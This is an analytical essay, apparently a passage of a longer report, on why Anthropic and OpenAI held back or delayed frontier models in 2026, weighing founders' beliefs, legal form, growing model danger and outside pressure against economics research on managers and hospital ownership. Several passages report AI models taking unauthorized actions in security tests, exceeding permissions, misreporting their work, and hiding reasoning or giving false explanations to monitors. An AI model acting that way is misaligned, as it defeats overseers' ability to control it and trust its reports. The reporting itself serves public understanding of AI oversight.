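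Anthropic was already a PBC in 2022, but its founders ran it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed. Anthropic is the best single case for the selection explanation because the founders' fears came first, then a costly delay, and only then the trust.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Under the company's policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer make such decisions. Directors appointed by the trust were at or near a majority of the board that spring, but no public account credits them or the trustees with the restriction.

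Anthropic restricted this class of model for about two months. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI #172* as giving the public "a Mythos-class model, alongside strong safeguards". So Anthropic had used the time to find a safer way to sell such a model, as one would expect from a staged release.

In August, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Four days later, OpenAI announced a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

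But at the end of August, Anthropic revealed that it too had paused, having stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company had probably already paused when it gave its assurance that it wouldn't need to. Mills and Sabin (2026) also point out this contrast in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

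Anthropic's leaders paused training in August even though the trust was unusually weak. Jay Kreps's seat was still empty, and the trust's directors had lost the majority that let them outvote the leaders. This shows that the trust's majority wasn't necessary for the pause, though the trust may still have had some influence because the trustees could have filled the seat at any time.

Anthropic released its next flagship on November 9 as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This probably reduces the expected harm a lot and the commercial gain only a little, because most customers don't need help attacking networks. The split is sensible caution, but it reveals little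 about how much Anthropic would sacrifice.

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic went public, Amodei described three delays that could cost the company more. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. It had limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It had also put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

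CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay in releasing a model. But the passage from Amodei's essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) describes a pause in pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns from enormous amounts of text. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

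These delays are surprising after what Anthropic told investors. When it published its prospectus in October, Mowshowitz concluded that the company would not limit the pace of frontier AI development on its own, but within five weeks it was doing so to some extent. Its founders and trustees had not changed, but the founders now held the Class F share, which made it practically impossible for public stockholders to vote them out.

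This is probably the best hint in either lab's history that a legal form made caution easier. A chief executive whom stockholders can't remove has less to fear from announcing a delay in the second week of trading. But that protection came from founder control, which isn't tied to a mission, and the trust had no known role in it. Anthropic may also have decided on the delay before the shares started trading. A prospectus is a bad place to promise costly restraint, whatever the founders intend.

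| Date | Decision | Legal form at the time | Who decided, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages | Nonprofit, which added a for-profit business in March | Staff and managers |
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic keeps Claude for research | PBC without a trust | Founders |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | For-profit under a nonprofit board | Managers, without telling the board, according to Toner |
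| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | PBC with a trust | Managers |
| September 2026 | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | PBC under a nonprofit, with the SSC | Managers, citing researchers' concerns |
| November 9, 2026 | Anthropic splits Fable 5.2 from Mythos 5.2 | PBC with a trust, shortly before listing | Managers |
| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic announces delays to releases and training | Listed PBC with a trust and the Class F share | Managers |

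The labs' managers made or announced every decision in the table, including the cautious ones and the launch of ChatGPT. Overseers may have privately influenced some of these decisions.

### Marketing, computing power and other reasons to wait

Some of this restraint may not have been about safety. 刘 reports that some readers of OpenAI's August announcement suspected it was fashionable marketing, while others asked whether "paused for safety" might become the standard excuse for a failed training run. Outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a failed run, because they can't inspect the models or the tests. In 2019, some researchers similarly thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to get attention.

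Marketing is a less plausible motive for what OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6.1 Astra than for an announcement that a model is too powerful to release. A company that wants to impress business customers would be unlikely to tell them that its new model exceeds its permissions and misreports its work. A bad training run also seems an unlikely explanation, because the tests the model failed were safety tests and OpenAI had a well-received successor ready within weeks.

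A shortage of computing power is a better explanation. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because GPT-6 Astra was using so much capacity. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports this alongside Altman's talk of a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. A company with too few chips might welcome a respectable reason to train less and launch later.

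The chip shortage doesn't fully explain the delay, though. A lab that only wanted to save computing power wouldn't have added as much new monitoring as OpenAI did, because monitoring uses computing power too. The shortage also doesn't explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over the particular tests it failed. OpenAI probably gave up less by waiting because chips were short, so the delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it would be at a company with chips to spare.

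Both labs were also preparing to sell shares in 2026. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that in June Anthropic asked the world's leading labs to slow down, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for a public offering at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. A rich company that is ahead might well want its rivals to stop advancing. In August, Nolan saw each lab trying to look more attentive to safety than the other without slowing so much that it lost customers.

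If Anthropic held back models to help sell shares, however, its prospectus would probably have stressed its caution. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic also announced its most expensive delays after the offering had raised $81 billion, too late to attract buyers. A critic could object that it withheld bad news from investors until it had their money. That complaint about candor would be fair, but it assumes that the delays were costly.

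A lab can also profit from a model it doesn't sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports a debate at both labs over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. A withheld model can help build its successor, and rivals can't copy it by training on its answers. It can also bring the company publicity, as when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Withholding a model would then cost the lab much less than the lost sales suggest, and could even put it further ahead of its rivals.

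Anthropic's November measures are harder to explain this way because they also restricted the company's own use of its models. Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one model, and CyberScoop reports that it will experiment with waiting two weeks before using frontier models to train future ones. A company that withheld its best model only to get ahead in private would do neither. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and these measures are consistent with that statement.

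In April, the computer scientist David Bau had argued against cynicism in *Dario's weird race to the top* (Bau, 2026), stressing that Anthropic was pausing when there was money to be made, with revenue from coding tools growing fast and OpenAI competing fiercely. He expected Wall Street and the national security establishment to press for a quick end to the pause, and thought that only leadership and conviction could resist them. The pause did end quickly, in June, but with safeguards that Anthropic hadn't had in April.

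These motives can coexist, since a single delay can protect the public, please regulators and free up some chips. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that labs need "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. Verification would make the labs' motives easier to judge, because outsiders could check what a model had done before its maker held it back.

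### More dangerous models as a third explanation

OpenAI and Anthropic have different founders and legal forms, but both became more cautious in the same few months of 2026. Both restricted access to new models, paused training in the summer and delayed a release in the autumn. The founders' original beliefs didn't change that year, and in the summer neither lab gave its overseers a new power over releases. Something that affected both labs is a more natural explanation, and there are several candidates.

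The first is that the models became more dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, and Meta reported behavior similar to the Hugging Face break-in. According to a Reuters report quoted by Slashdot, OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents of its agents behaving badly by mid-September, and the number was still rising. Altman told reporters in August that no single event had been decisive, and pointed to a series of research findings that models were misaligned to varying degrees (杨, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*).

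The earlier model of leaders and overseers shows why greater danger could make both labs cautious. Suppose again that a launch has a gain of 10, and that leaders give harm a weight of 2 and overseers a weight of 3.

| Expected harm | Leaders count it as | Overseers count it as | Leaders alone | Leaders with overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 | Release | Release |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | Release | Hold back |
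| 6 | 12 | 18 | Hold back | Hold back |

When the expected harm rises from 3 to 6, the leaders hold the model back instead of releasing it, although they care about harm as much as before. The overseers change the decision only in the middle row. If the models of early 2026 were like the first row and those of the autumn like the last, both labs would have become more cautious with or without overseers.

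Danger is an incomplete explanation because the weight leaders give to harm also matters. Leaders who gave it a weight of 1 would count a harm of 6 as 6 and still launch. Danger may explain when OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, while founders' beliefs or legal form explain why they responded to it at all. Researchers could separate these explanations only by observing how a lab with indifferent leaders and no strong overseers responds to the same danger.

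Incidents also can't explain every delay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei insisted no security incident had prompted the delay to pretraining, and wrote that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Alarming incidents over the summer may still have changed what he considered safe enough.

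**Pressure from employees.** More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. Amodei, Clark and Pachocki signed it. Some people in the industry saw the August pauses as a direct result of the letter.

If a lab ignores its employees, they can punish it by leaving. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and other senior people in safety and ethics. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had brought Altman back against the board's wishes by threatening to leave. So employees may have been a stronger check on management in 2026 than the people formally responsible for overseeing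 it.

Three months later, their fears had grown. According to Mills, more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees no longer believed the labs could safely release their most powerful internal models. Researchers hadn't found technical ways to control these models, though some insiders thought the problem could be solved. Some of the models appeared to hide their reasoning or give false explanations to the people monitoring them.

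Employees who knew about the risks also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Their two labs have some of the strongest legal commitments to a mission in the industry, but these employees evidently weren't relying on a trust or a committee to prevent that. The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to reporters, so they may not speak for most of their colleagues. But staff see much more of a lab's decision-making than outsiders do, so their doubts count somewhat against both the idea that legal form constrains these labs and the idea that their founders' good intentions do.

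The US government put pressure on both labs throughout the summer. It had already asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and directed Anthropic to restrict two models, and both labs faced a voluntary federal review of new models, though details of the review weren't public. TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI's August slowdown, and reproduced a post that Sanders had published on August 10. That post came too late to start the training pause, which must have begun by about August 4, because OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused for two weeks.

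Officials could have had more influence in September, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. At that meeting, on September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. OpenAI's managers knew that another rogue agent would look bad that week, but the failed tests gave them a reason to wait even without the meeting.

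The accord can't explain anything the labs did before they expected it, including Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in April, but it may have more influence on later decisions. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Four of those six are ordinary companies. If they become more cautious under the accord, the labs whose legal forms bind them to a mission will stand out less, and any effect of those forms will be even harder to detect.

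**The two labs' proposals for limits.** Both labs ended the year asking for rules that would apply to their rivals as well. When Altman and Brockman called on November 30 for limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, they proposed to measure it with perplexity, a yardstick suggested by Pachocki. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$ to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is

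$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model that gives each a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. A perplexity limit would forbid labs from going below a certain perplexity until they had shown their safeguards were adequate.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. Mills describes reinforcement learning as one reason models have become harder to control, so a badly chosen limit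 could make them more dangerous.

Amodei prefers to block the training or release of more capable models until safeguards improve to match. He suggested that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. These proposals fit the view that competition limits both labs' caution. A trust or nonprofit board can tell its own lab to wait, but it can't stop a rival from launching in the meantime.

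## How other industries have separated the effect of leaders from the effect of legal form

Two labs are too few to separate the effects of leaders and legal form, but economists have studied the same problem in industries with hundreds of companies or hospitals. Companies choose their leaders, leaders help choose the people who oversee them, and owners choose the legal form, so all three tend to change together. The most useful studies look at changes with unrelated causes, such as a chief executive's heart attack. None of them measured caution about releases, so they are more useful for designing tests of AI labs than for predicting the results.

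### Managers who moved between companies

*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) examines whether managers keep their habits when they change companies. If a company starts buying other firms soon after it hires someone who did the same elsewhere, the manager may be the reason. The study followed slightly more than 500 top managers across about 600 large US companies between 1969 and 1999. Each manager had worked at two or more of the companies, for at least three years at each.

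In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \beta X_{it} + \lambda_m + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is a policy of company $i$ in year $t$, such as how many firms it buys. The term $\alpha_t$ covers whatever affected all companies that year, $\gamma_i$ is the company's usual level of that policy, and $X_{it}$ stands for changing conditions such as the company's size and cash flow. The manager's personal effect is $\lambda_m$, which is the same at every company where that manager works, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is everything left over.

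Adding the managers' effects to the equation raised the share of variation it explained by more than four percentage points on average. The share rose from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions, but only from 39% to 41% for debt.

Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether the second company's policy had changed before the manager arrived. For each unit that a manager's first company spent on research above the equation's prediction, the second company spent 0.65 of a unit above it. When they pretended that managers had joined the second company three years earlier than they did, the figure fell to 0.09. The second company's policy therefore changed only after the manager arrived.

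The weakness is that companies choose whom to hire. A board that has already decided to buy its rivals will look for an executive who has bought companies before, and may wait for that person to arrive before it starts. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledged this, writing that they did not hope to estimate managers' causal effect, because nobody assigns executives to companies at random. The same problem applies to AI labs, since a cautious researcher who joins Anthropic may be responding to its caution more than adding to it.

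### Leaders whose departure nobody chose

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, tried to avoid this problem by studying departures that the company had not chosen. *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), a summary of an earlier draft, describes a sample of 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007, in which some chief executives left because of death, poor health or natural retirement. The economists found no significant abnormal changes in the companies' growth, investment, debt or profitability after these departures.

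The published paper adds a comparison between kinds of chief executive departure. When a chief executive left for reasons outside the company's control, the company's policies changed no more than usual. After other departures, they changed more than usual, especially if the company probably had many candidates to choose from. This suggests that boards often want a new direction first and then find a leader to take it.

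Fee and colleagues' findings seem to contradict Bertrand and Schoar's, partly because a board that was happy with the old strategy will probably replace a chief executive who dies with someone similar. Suppose a lab's chief executive holds back 60% of its risky models and then dies, and the board appoints a successor who also holds back 60%. The share stays the same, even though a different successor might have held back only 20%. Leaders can therefore matter a great deal in a company where replacing one has no visible effect, and the most important decision in such a company is the choice of successor.

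Bertrand and Schoar relied partly on F-tests, a standard check of whether a group of added terms explains more than chance would. But Fee and colleagues consider those tests inappropriate for finding managers' styles, and found that managers did not carry a style from one employer to the next.

Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar's results and mostly got weaker ones. They then randomly assigned managers in the data to companies where they had never worked and ran the analysis again. The results were generally as strong as those from the managers' real careers. This can happen because a company's debt, for example, often stays high or low for several years. A variable that covers a few consecutive years will fit such a period whichever manager it represents. Much of the variation that Bertrand and Schoar attributed to managers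 may therefore have had nothing to do with them.

Even so, leaders are not interchangeable. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) covers 449 deaths of chief executives at listed US companies between 1980 and 2012, of which 152 were sudden. In the four trading days around the news of a sudden death, the share price fell by an average of about 1% relative to the market, which could easily be chance. But in a tenth of the cases it fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%. The spread of returns was nearly twice what it had been shortly before the deaths. Investors thought that some companies had lost a very good leader and that others were better off without theirs, and the resulting price changes nearly canceled out in the average.

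Profits also barely changed on average after sudden deaths, but the changes varied unusually widely between companies, especially where the chief executive was a founder. Jenter and colleagues found no such variation after deaths that followed an illness. They point out that Fee and colleagues combined the two kinds of death, which may be why the earlier team found so little.

| Sudden death of | Average change in share price over four days |
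|---|---|
| All founders | −1.0% |
| Founders under 59 | −5.9% |
| Founders over 65 | +7.0% |
| All chief executives who were not founders | −1.0% |

Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control or are harder to remove, which would make a good founder more valuable and a bad one more damaging. Founders' beliefs may matter more at AI labs for the same reason. But this evidence is indirect, because share prices reflect what investors expect to earn rather than how much care a company takes, and half of the companies in the full sample had annual sales of $85 million or less.

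An older case more closely resembles a lab holding back a model. Demsetz and Lehn (1985), in *The Structure of Corporate Ownership*, mention that Walt Disney kept a large library of the company's films off television, which investors attributed to his personal preference. Shortly after he died, the share price rose by 25%. A dominant owner had kept finished products from the market at the shareholders' expense, though no trust or nonprofit required it. Demsetz and Lehn offer this as an anecdote, and investors may have had other reasons to buy. But it illustrates how much the selection explanation can account for and how quickly one person's restraint can end.

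### Owners and boards as the result of choices

Demsetz and Lehn mainly studied ownership, using data on 511 large US companies in which the five biggest shareholders together held anywhere from about 1% to 87% of the stock. Economists had long worried that if a company had thousands of small owners, managers would neglect profit because no owner was big enough to supervise them. Demsetz and Lehn replied that owners choose how concentrated their holdings are, and that the choice depends on the business. Ownership was more concentrated at smaller companies and at those with unstable profits, where close supervision is more useful. It was less concentrated at utilities and banks, where regulators do some of the supervising.

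They found no significant relationship between concentrated ownership and profit. Ownership may still matter, because selection can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. Suppose close supervision raises the profit rate from 5% to 10% at companies that are hard to manage, while other companies earn 10% without it. If only the hard-to-manage companies adopt it, every company earns 10% and supervision looks useless. Mission-bound forms could look useless for the same reason if the labs that adopted them were the ones whose leaders faced the strongest temptations.

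The study covers only five years of accounting profits, and its full equation explains just 10% of the differences in them. Demsetz and Villalonga (2001) later wrote that studies of ownership and performance seemed to have conflicting results.

Newspapers and broadcasters were an exception, and they resemble AI labs. After allowing for size, risk and regulation, Demsetz and Lehn found that the five largest family and individual shareholders owned 13 percentage points more of media companies than of other companies. They attributed this to some owners who enjoy influencing public opinion and will give up profit to do it, and so keep enough stock to stay in control. The Bancroft family owned 56% of Dow Jones, which published The Wall Street Journal. In 1984 the company tried to issue shares with ten votes each, which its chairman said would protect its "quasi public trust philosophy".

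Anthropic's founders gave a similar reason for their Class F share. In both cases, people who already cared about something besides profit arranged the votes so they could keep acting on it. The Bancrofts might have protected the Journal's independence just as carefully with ordinary shares while they held a majority. Extra votes also protect a mission only while the people who hold them want to protect it, and in 2007 the family agreed to sell Dow Jones to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation.

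Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, model a board as the outcome of bargaining between the chief executive and the existing directors. The company's early results first give everyone an idea of the chief executive's ability. The two sides then negotiate over pay and who will fill the vacant seats. The chief executive prefers friendly directors, and the board prefers to stay independent. Finally, the directors decide whether to investigate the chief executive more closely, which takes effort, and whether to appoint a replacement. More independent directors are more willing to investigate.

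In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a chief executive who has done exceptionally well is hard to replace and can therefore bargain for a friendlier board. The model predicts that a board becomes less independent the longer a chief executive stays, and that it adds independent directors after bad results. Their 2003 survey of the research, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, reports strong evidence for both predictions, though they were judging support for their own model. It also reports that most studies found no link between a company's performance and its share of outside directors.

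If Hermalin and Weisbach are right, overseers lose independence as a company succeeds, just when it has the most to gain from a risky launch. Anthropic instead planned for its trust to gain power as the company matured. In 2026 both happened to some extent. The founders gained their extra votes just before a record share offering, when investors were eager to buy, but they did not change the trust's seats. Anthropic's chief executive also has less bargaining power than the chief executive in Hermalin and Weisbach's model, because the trustees choose their own successors.

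The model is about finding out whether a chief executive is competent, and it assumes that directors want good financial results. It doesn't cover directors who think the chief executive is very able but too willing to risk other people's lives.

### Hospitals that changed their legal form

Hospitals offer a more direct test of legal form, because many have switched between nonprofit and for-profit status while staying in the same building and serving the same town. *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) identifies 180 American hospitals that changed from government or nonprofit ownership to for-profit between 1984 and 1995, and 148 that changed in the other direction. It links these records to a survey of elderly people to check whether patients died within 30 days, six months or a year of admission.

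They used a version of difference in differences. They compared each hospital with itself at several stages, from five or more years before the change to three or more years after it, and used hospitals that hadn't switched to account for national trends. They also adjusted for patients' age, diagnoses and disabilities. The periods before the change mattered because a hospital that was already getting worse might have continued to do so under any owner.

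Picone and colleagues found that in the first two years after a hospital became for-profit, more of its patients died, its staff shrank and its profits rose markedly. The increase in deaths was much smaller after that. They saw no similar decline in quality of care at hospitals that stopped being for-profit. Any change of ownership can be disruptive, but if disruption alone had caused the extra deaths, they should have appeared after both kinds of change.

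The result fits Glaeser and Shleifer's model, in which a nonprofit's founder has less reason to cut quality that customers can't see. Patients notice the food and the waiting room but are less likely to notice poor planning for their care after they go home.

The evidence is thinner than it looks, because only 2,592 of the 73,503 admissions in the final sample were at the 133 hospitals that became for-profit. That is about 20 patients per hospital, over as many as 12 years. Only 949 admissions were at the 81 hospitals that stopped being for-profit, so the study could easily have missed an effect there.

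A later study in the medical journal JAMA by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha found that hospitals' finances improved after they became for-profit but that quality and death rates did not differ, according to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* The study compared 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 others, over the two years before and the two years after each change, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*. AJMC reports that Jha called the choice between for-profit and nonprofit status "a distraction" from improving care.

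The two studies cover different decades and different patients, so both could be right. But neither removes selection completely. AJMC reports that the hospitals in the later study had been losing money before they converted. If new owners cut corners but also brought money that a failing hospital needed, the two effects might have canceled out. *Changes in Hospital Quality after Conversion in Ownership Status* (Farsi, 2004) found that quality at converting hospitals in California had changed before the conversion. In a simple before-and-after comparison, a trend that began before conversion would look like an effect of the new legal form.

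Patients' choices cause a similar problem in dialysis. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* compares about 366,000 patients at for-profit centers with 34,000 at nonprofit ones. Before any adjustment, the nonprofit centers' patients seem to have been hospitalized 5% less often. Adjusting for age, race, sex and time on dialysis reduces the gap to 4%. Also adjusting for region and how long the center has had its owner reduces it to 2%, and it disappears after adjusting for the care patients had before dialysis and how doctors first connected them to the machine. Patients at nonprofit centers seem to have arrived in better condition. The last comparison includes only about 252,000 patients because many records were incomplete, so part of the change could come from excluding the other patients.

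Health economists can sometimes avoid this problem by using where people live. Picone and colleagues considered doing so, but their data didn't include patients' zip codes. In a study of whether nonprofit nursing homes are safer, for example, healthier people may choose nonprofit homes, but they probably didn't choose their address years earlier with that in mind. Researchers can therefore approximate random assignment by comparing people who live closer to a nonprofit home with people who live closer to a for-profit one.

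In an invented example, 60% of the first group and 20% of the second go to a nonprofit home. Within a year, 10% of the first group and 12% of the second have a serious fall. If distance affects falls only through the choice of home, the effect of going to a nonprofit home is

$$\frac{10\% - 12\%}{60\% - 20\%} = -5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The groups differ by only two points because living nearby changed the choice of just 40% of people. The method fails if the groups differ in other ways, for example because nonprofit homes tend to be in richer neighborhoods.

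A similar test for AI labs would need a factor that pushed some labs towards a mission-bound form but was unrelated to their founders' beliefs or the danger of their models. Distance has no obvious equivalent here, because founders can incorporate in almost any state.

### Tests for AI labs

Researchers would first need an outcome they could observe, such as what a lab does when a model fails one of the lab's own safety tests. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra would count as caution by this measure. Labs could improve their scores by writing easier tests, so researchers would have to record the tests before the results came in.

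The best evidence would come from a founder who left suddenly for reasons unrelated to the lab, such as illness. A resignation over safety would be much weaker evidence, because the dispute might change the lab's releases even if the founder stayed. Altman's removal in 2023 is also limited as evidence, because the board chose to remove him and the removal lasted only days. If founders' beliefs explain why labs hold back models, a lab should become bolder under a successor who is less worried about AI. If legal form explains it, the overseers should limit how much bolder the lab gets.

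Fee and colleagues' results complicate this test. If Anthropic lost Dario Amodei and its releases didn't change, that might be because the trust's directors had insisted on an equally cautious successor. That would be an effect of the legal form, but it wouldn't show up as a change in releases. Researchers would need to know which other candidates the board had considered.

Anthropic's share price could provide a second measure now that the company is listed. If investors believed a founder was holding back profitable models, as Disney had held back films, the price might rise when that founder left unexpectedly. It should rise less if they also believed the trust would keep holding the models back. But the company would also lose the founder's talent, which could lower the price and hide any gain from hopes of faster launches.

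**Changes that regulators impose.** OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general comes closest to a legal form that founders' beliefs didn't cause, but it mostly protected powers that OpenAI's own board had already created. Officials also choose which labs to act against, and they may act because a lab has become careless or when the public is already pressing it to slow down.

A law applying to every lab above a certain size would be a better test, particularly if it gave each lab's safety committee the power to stop a launch. Labs with worried and unworried founders would get the same oversight at the same time. If only founders' beliefs mattered, the gap between the two groups should stay the same. If oversight mattered, the labs with less worried founders should change most, since their committees would have more to object to. Following Picone and colleagues, researchers should compare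 several periods before and after the law, because labs would see it coming and might launch early.

In 2023, Anthropic planned to let its trust elect more directors over time. If the date the trust gained its majority had been fixed years ahead, it couldn't have depended on how dangerous the latest model was, so researchers could have compared launches just before and just after it. In practice, the trustees decided when to fill the seats, and their majority was short-lived. Leaders who expected a majority soon might also have become more careful before it arrived. A clear jump in caution would support the constraint explanation, but no jump would be weak evidence against it.

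### When Anthropic's founders lose their votes

Anthropic's charter sets a condition for ending the Class F share, and its end should separate the founders' power from the trust's. Lichtenberg reports that the share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven co-founders remain in the holding company. The founders would still have 50.1% of the general vote if four of them left, but if a fifth left and nobody returned, the share would disappear after 90 days.

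The trust's special share doesn't expire, so the trust would keep electing a majority of the board. Public stockholders, who can't outvote the founders today, would presumably elect the remaining directors. The charter would end the founders' control but leave the trust in place, whereas researchers in the studies of leaders and hospitals had to assume that only one thing changed at a time.

| Explanation | Releases after the founders lose control | Other signs to look for |
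|---|---|---|
| Selection | Bolder if the new leaders fear AI less, and unchanged if they fear it as much | Overseers accept whatever the leaders decide |
| Constraint, through the trust | About as cautious as before, even if the new leaders want to move faster | More disputes, blocked launches or a replaced chief executive |
| Constraint, through the founders' votes | Bolder even if the leaders' beliefs are the same, because stockholders have more influence | Faster launches after complaints from investors |

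The first two rows differ only if the new leaders are less cautious than the founders. If Amodei's successor is a colleague who shares his fears, both explanations predict that little will change. But the trust's directors would have a large part in choosing that successor, and they would probably appoint somebody much bolder only if they had become bolder themselves, in which case they wouldn't resist. A careful board would therefore try to prevent the most informative case, in which it has to restrain a careless chief executive.

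The timing would be unclear too. If each founder independently had a 10% chance of leaving the holding company each year, the chance that at least five had left within ten years would be about 54%. By then the models, the rivals and the law would be different. The founders would also have left one at a time, so their influence could fade long before their votes disappeared. After that, the board might still change slowly, because its directors would serve staggered terms.

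The founders can also influence when they leave. Some might stay in the holding company because they distrust their successors, or leave because they are satisfied with them. If founders left only when the lab was in careful hands, its later caution would look like proof that the trust works. This is the same selection problem as before, but it arises from the founders' departures instead of the founding.

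Luck alone could also produce a misleading result. Suppose Anthropic had been holding back 40% of its risky models, and finished five in the year after the share disappeared. Even if nothing about its caution had changed, the chance that it would hold back one or none of the five is

$$0.6^5 + 5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6^4 \approx 34\%$$

An apparent fall from 40% to 20% or less would therefore happen by chance about a third of the time. Jenter and colleagues studied 152 sudden deaths, and Picone and colleagues studied 133 hospitals that became for-profit, but Anthropic's founders can lose their votes only once.
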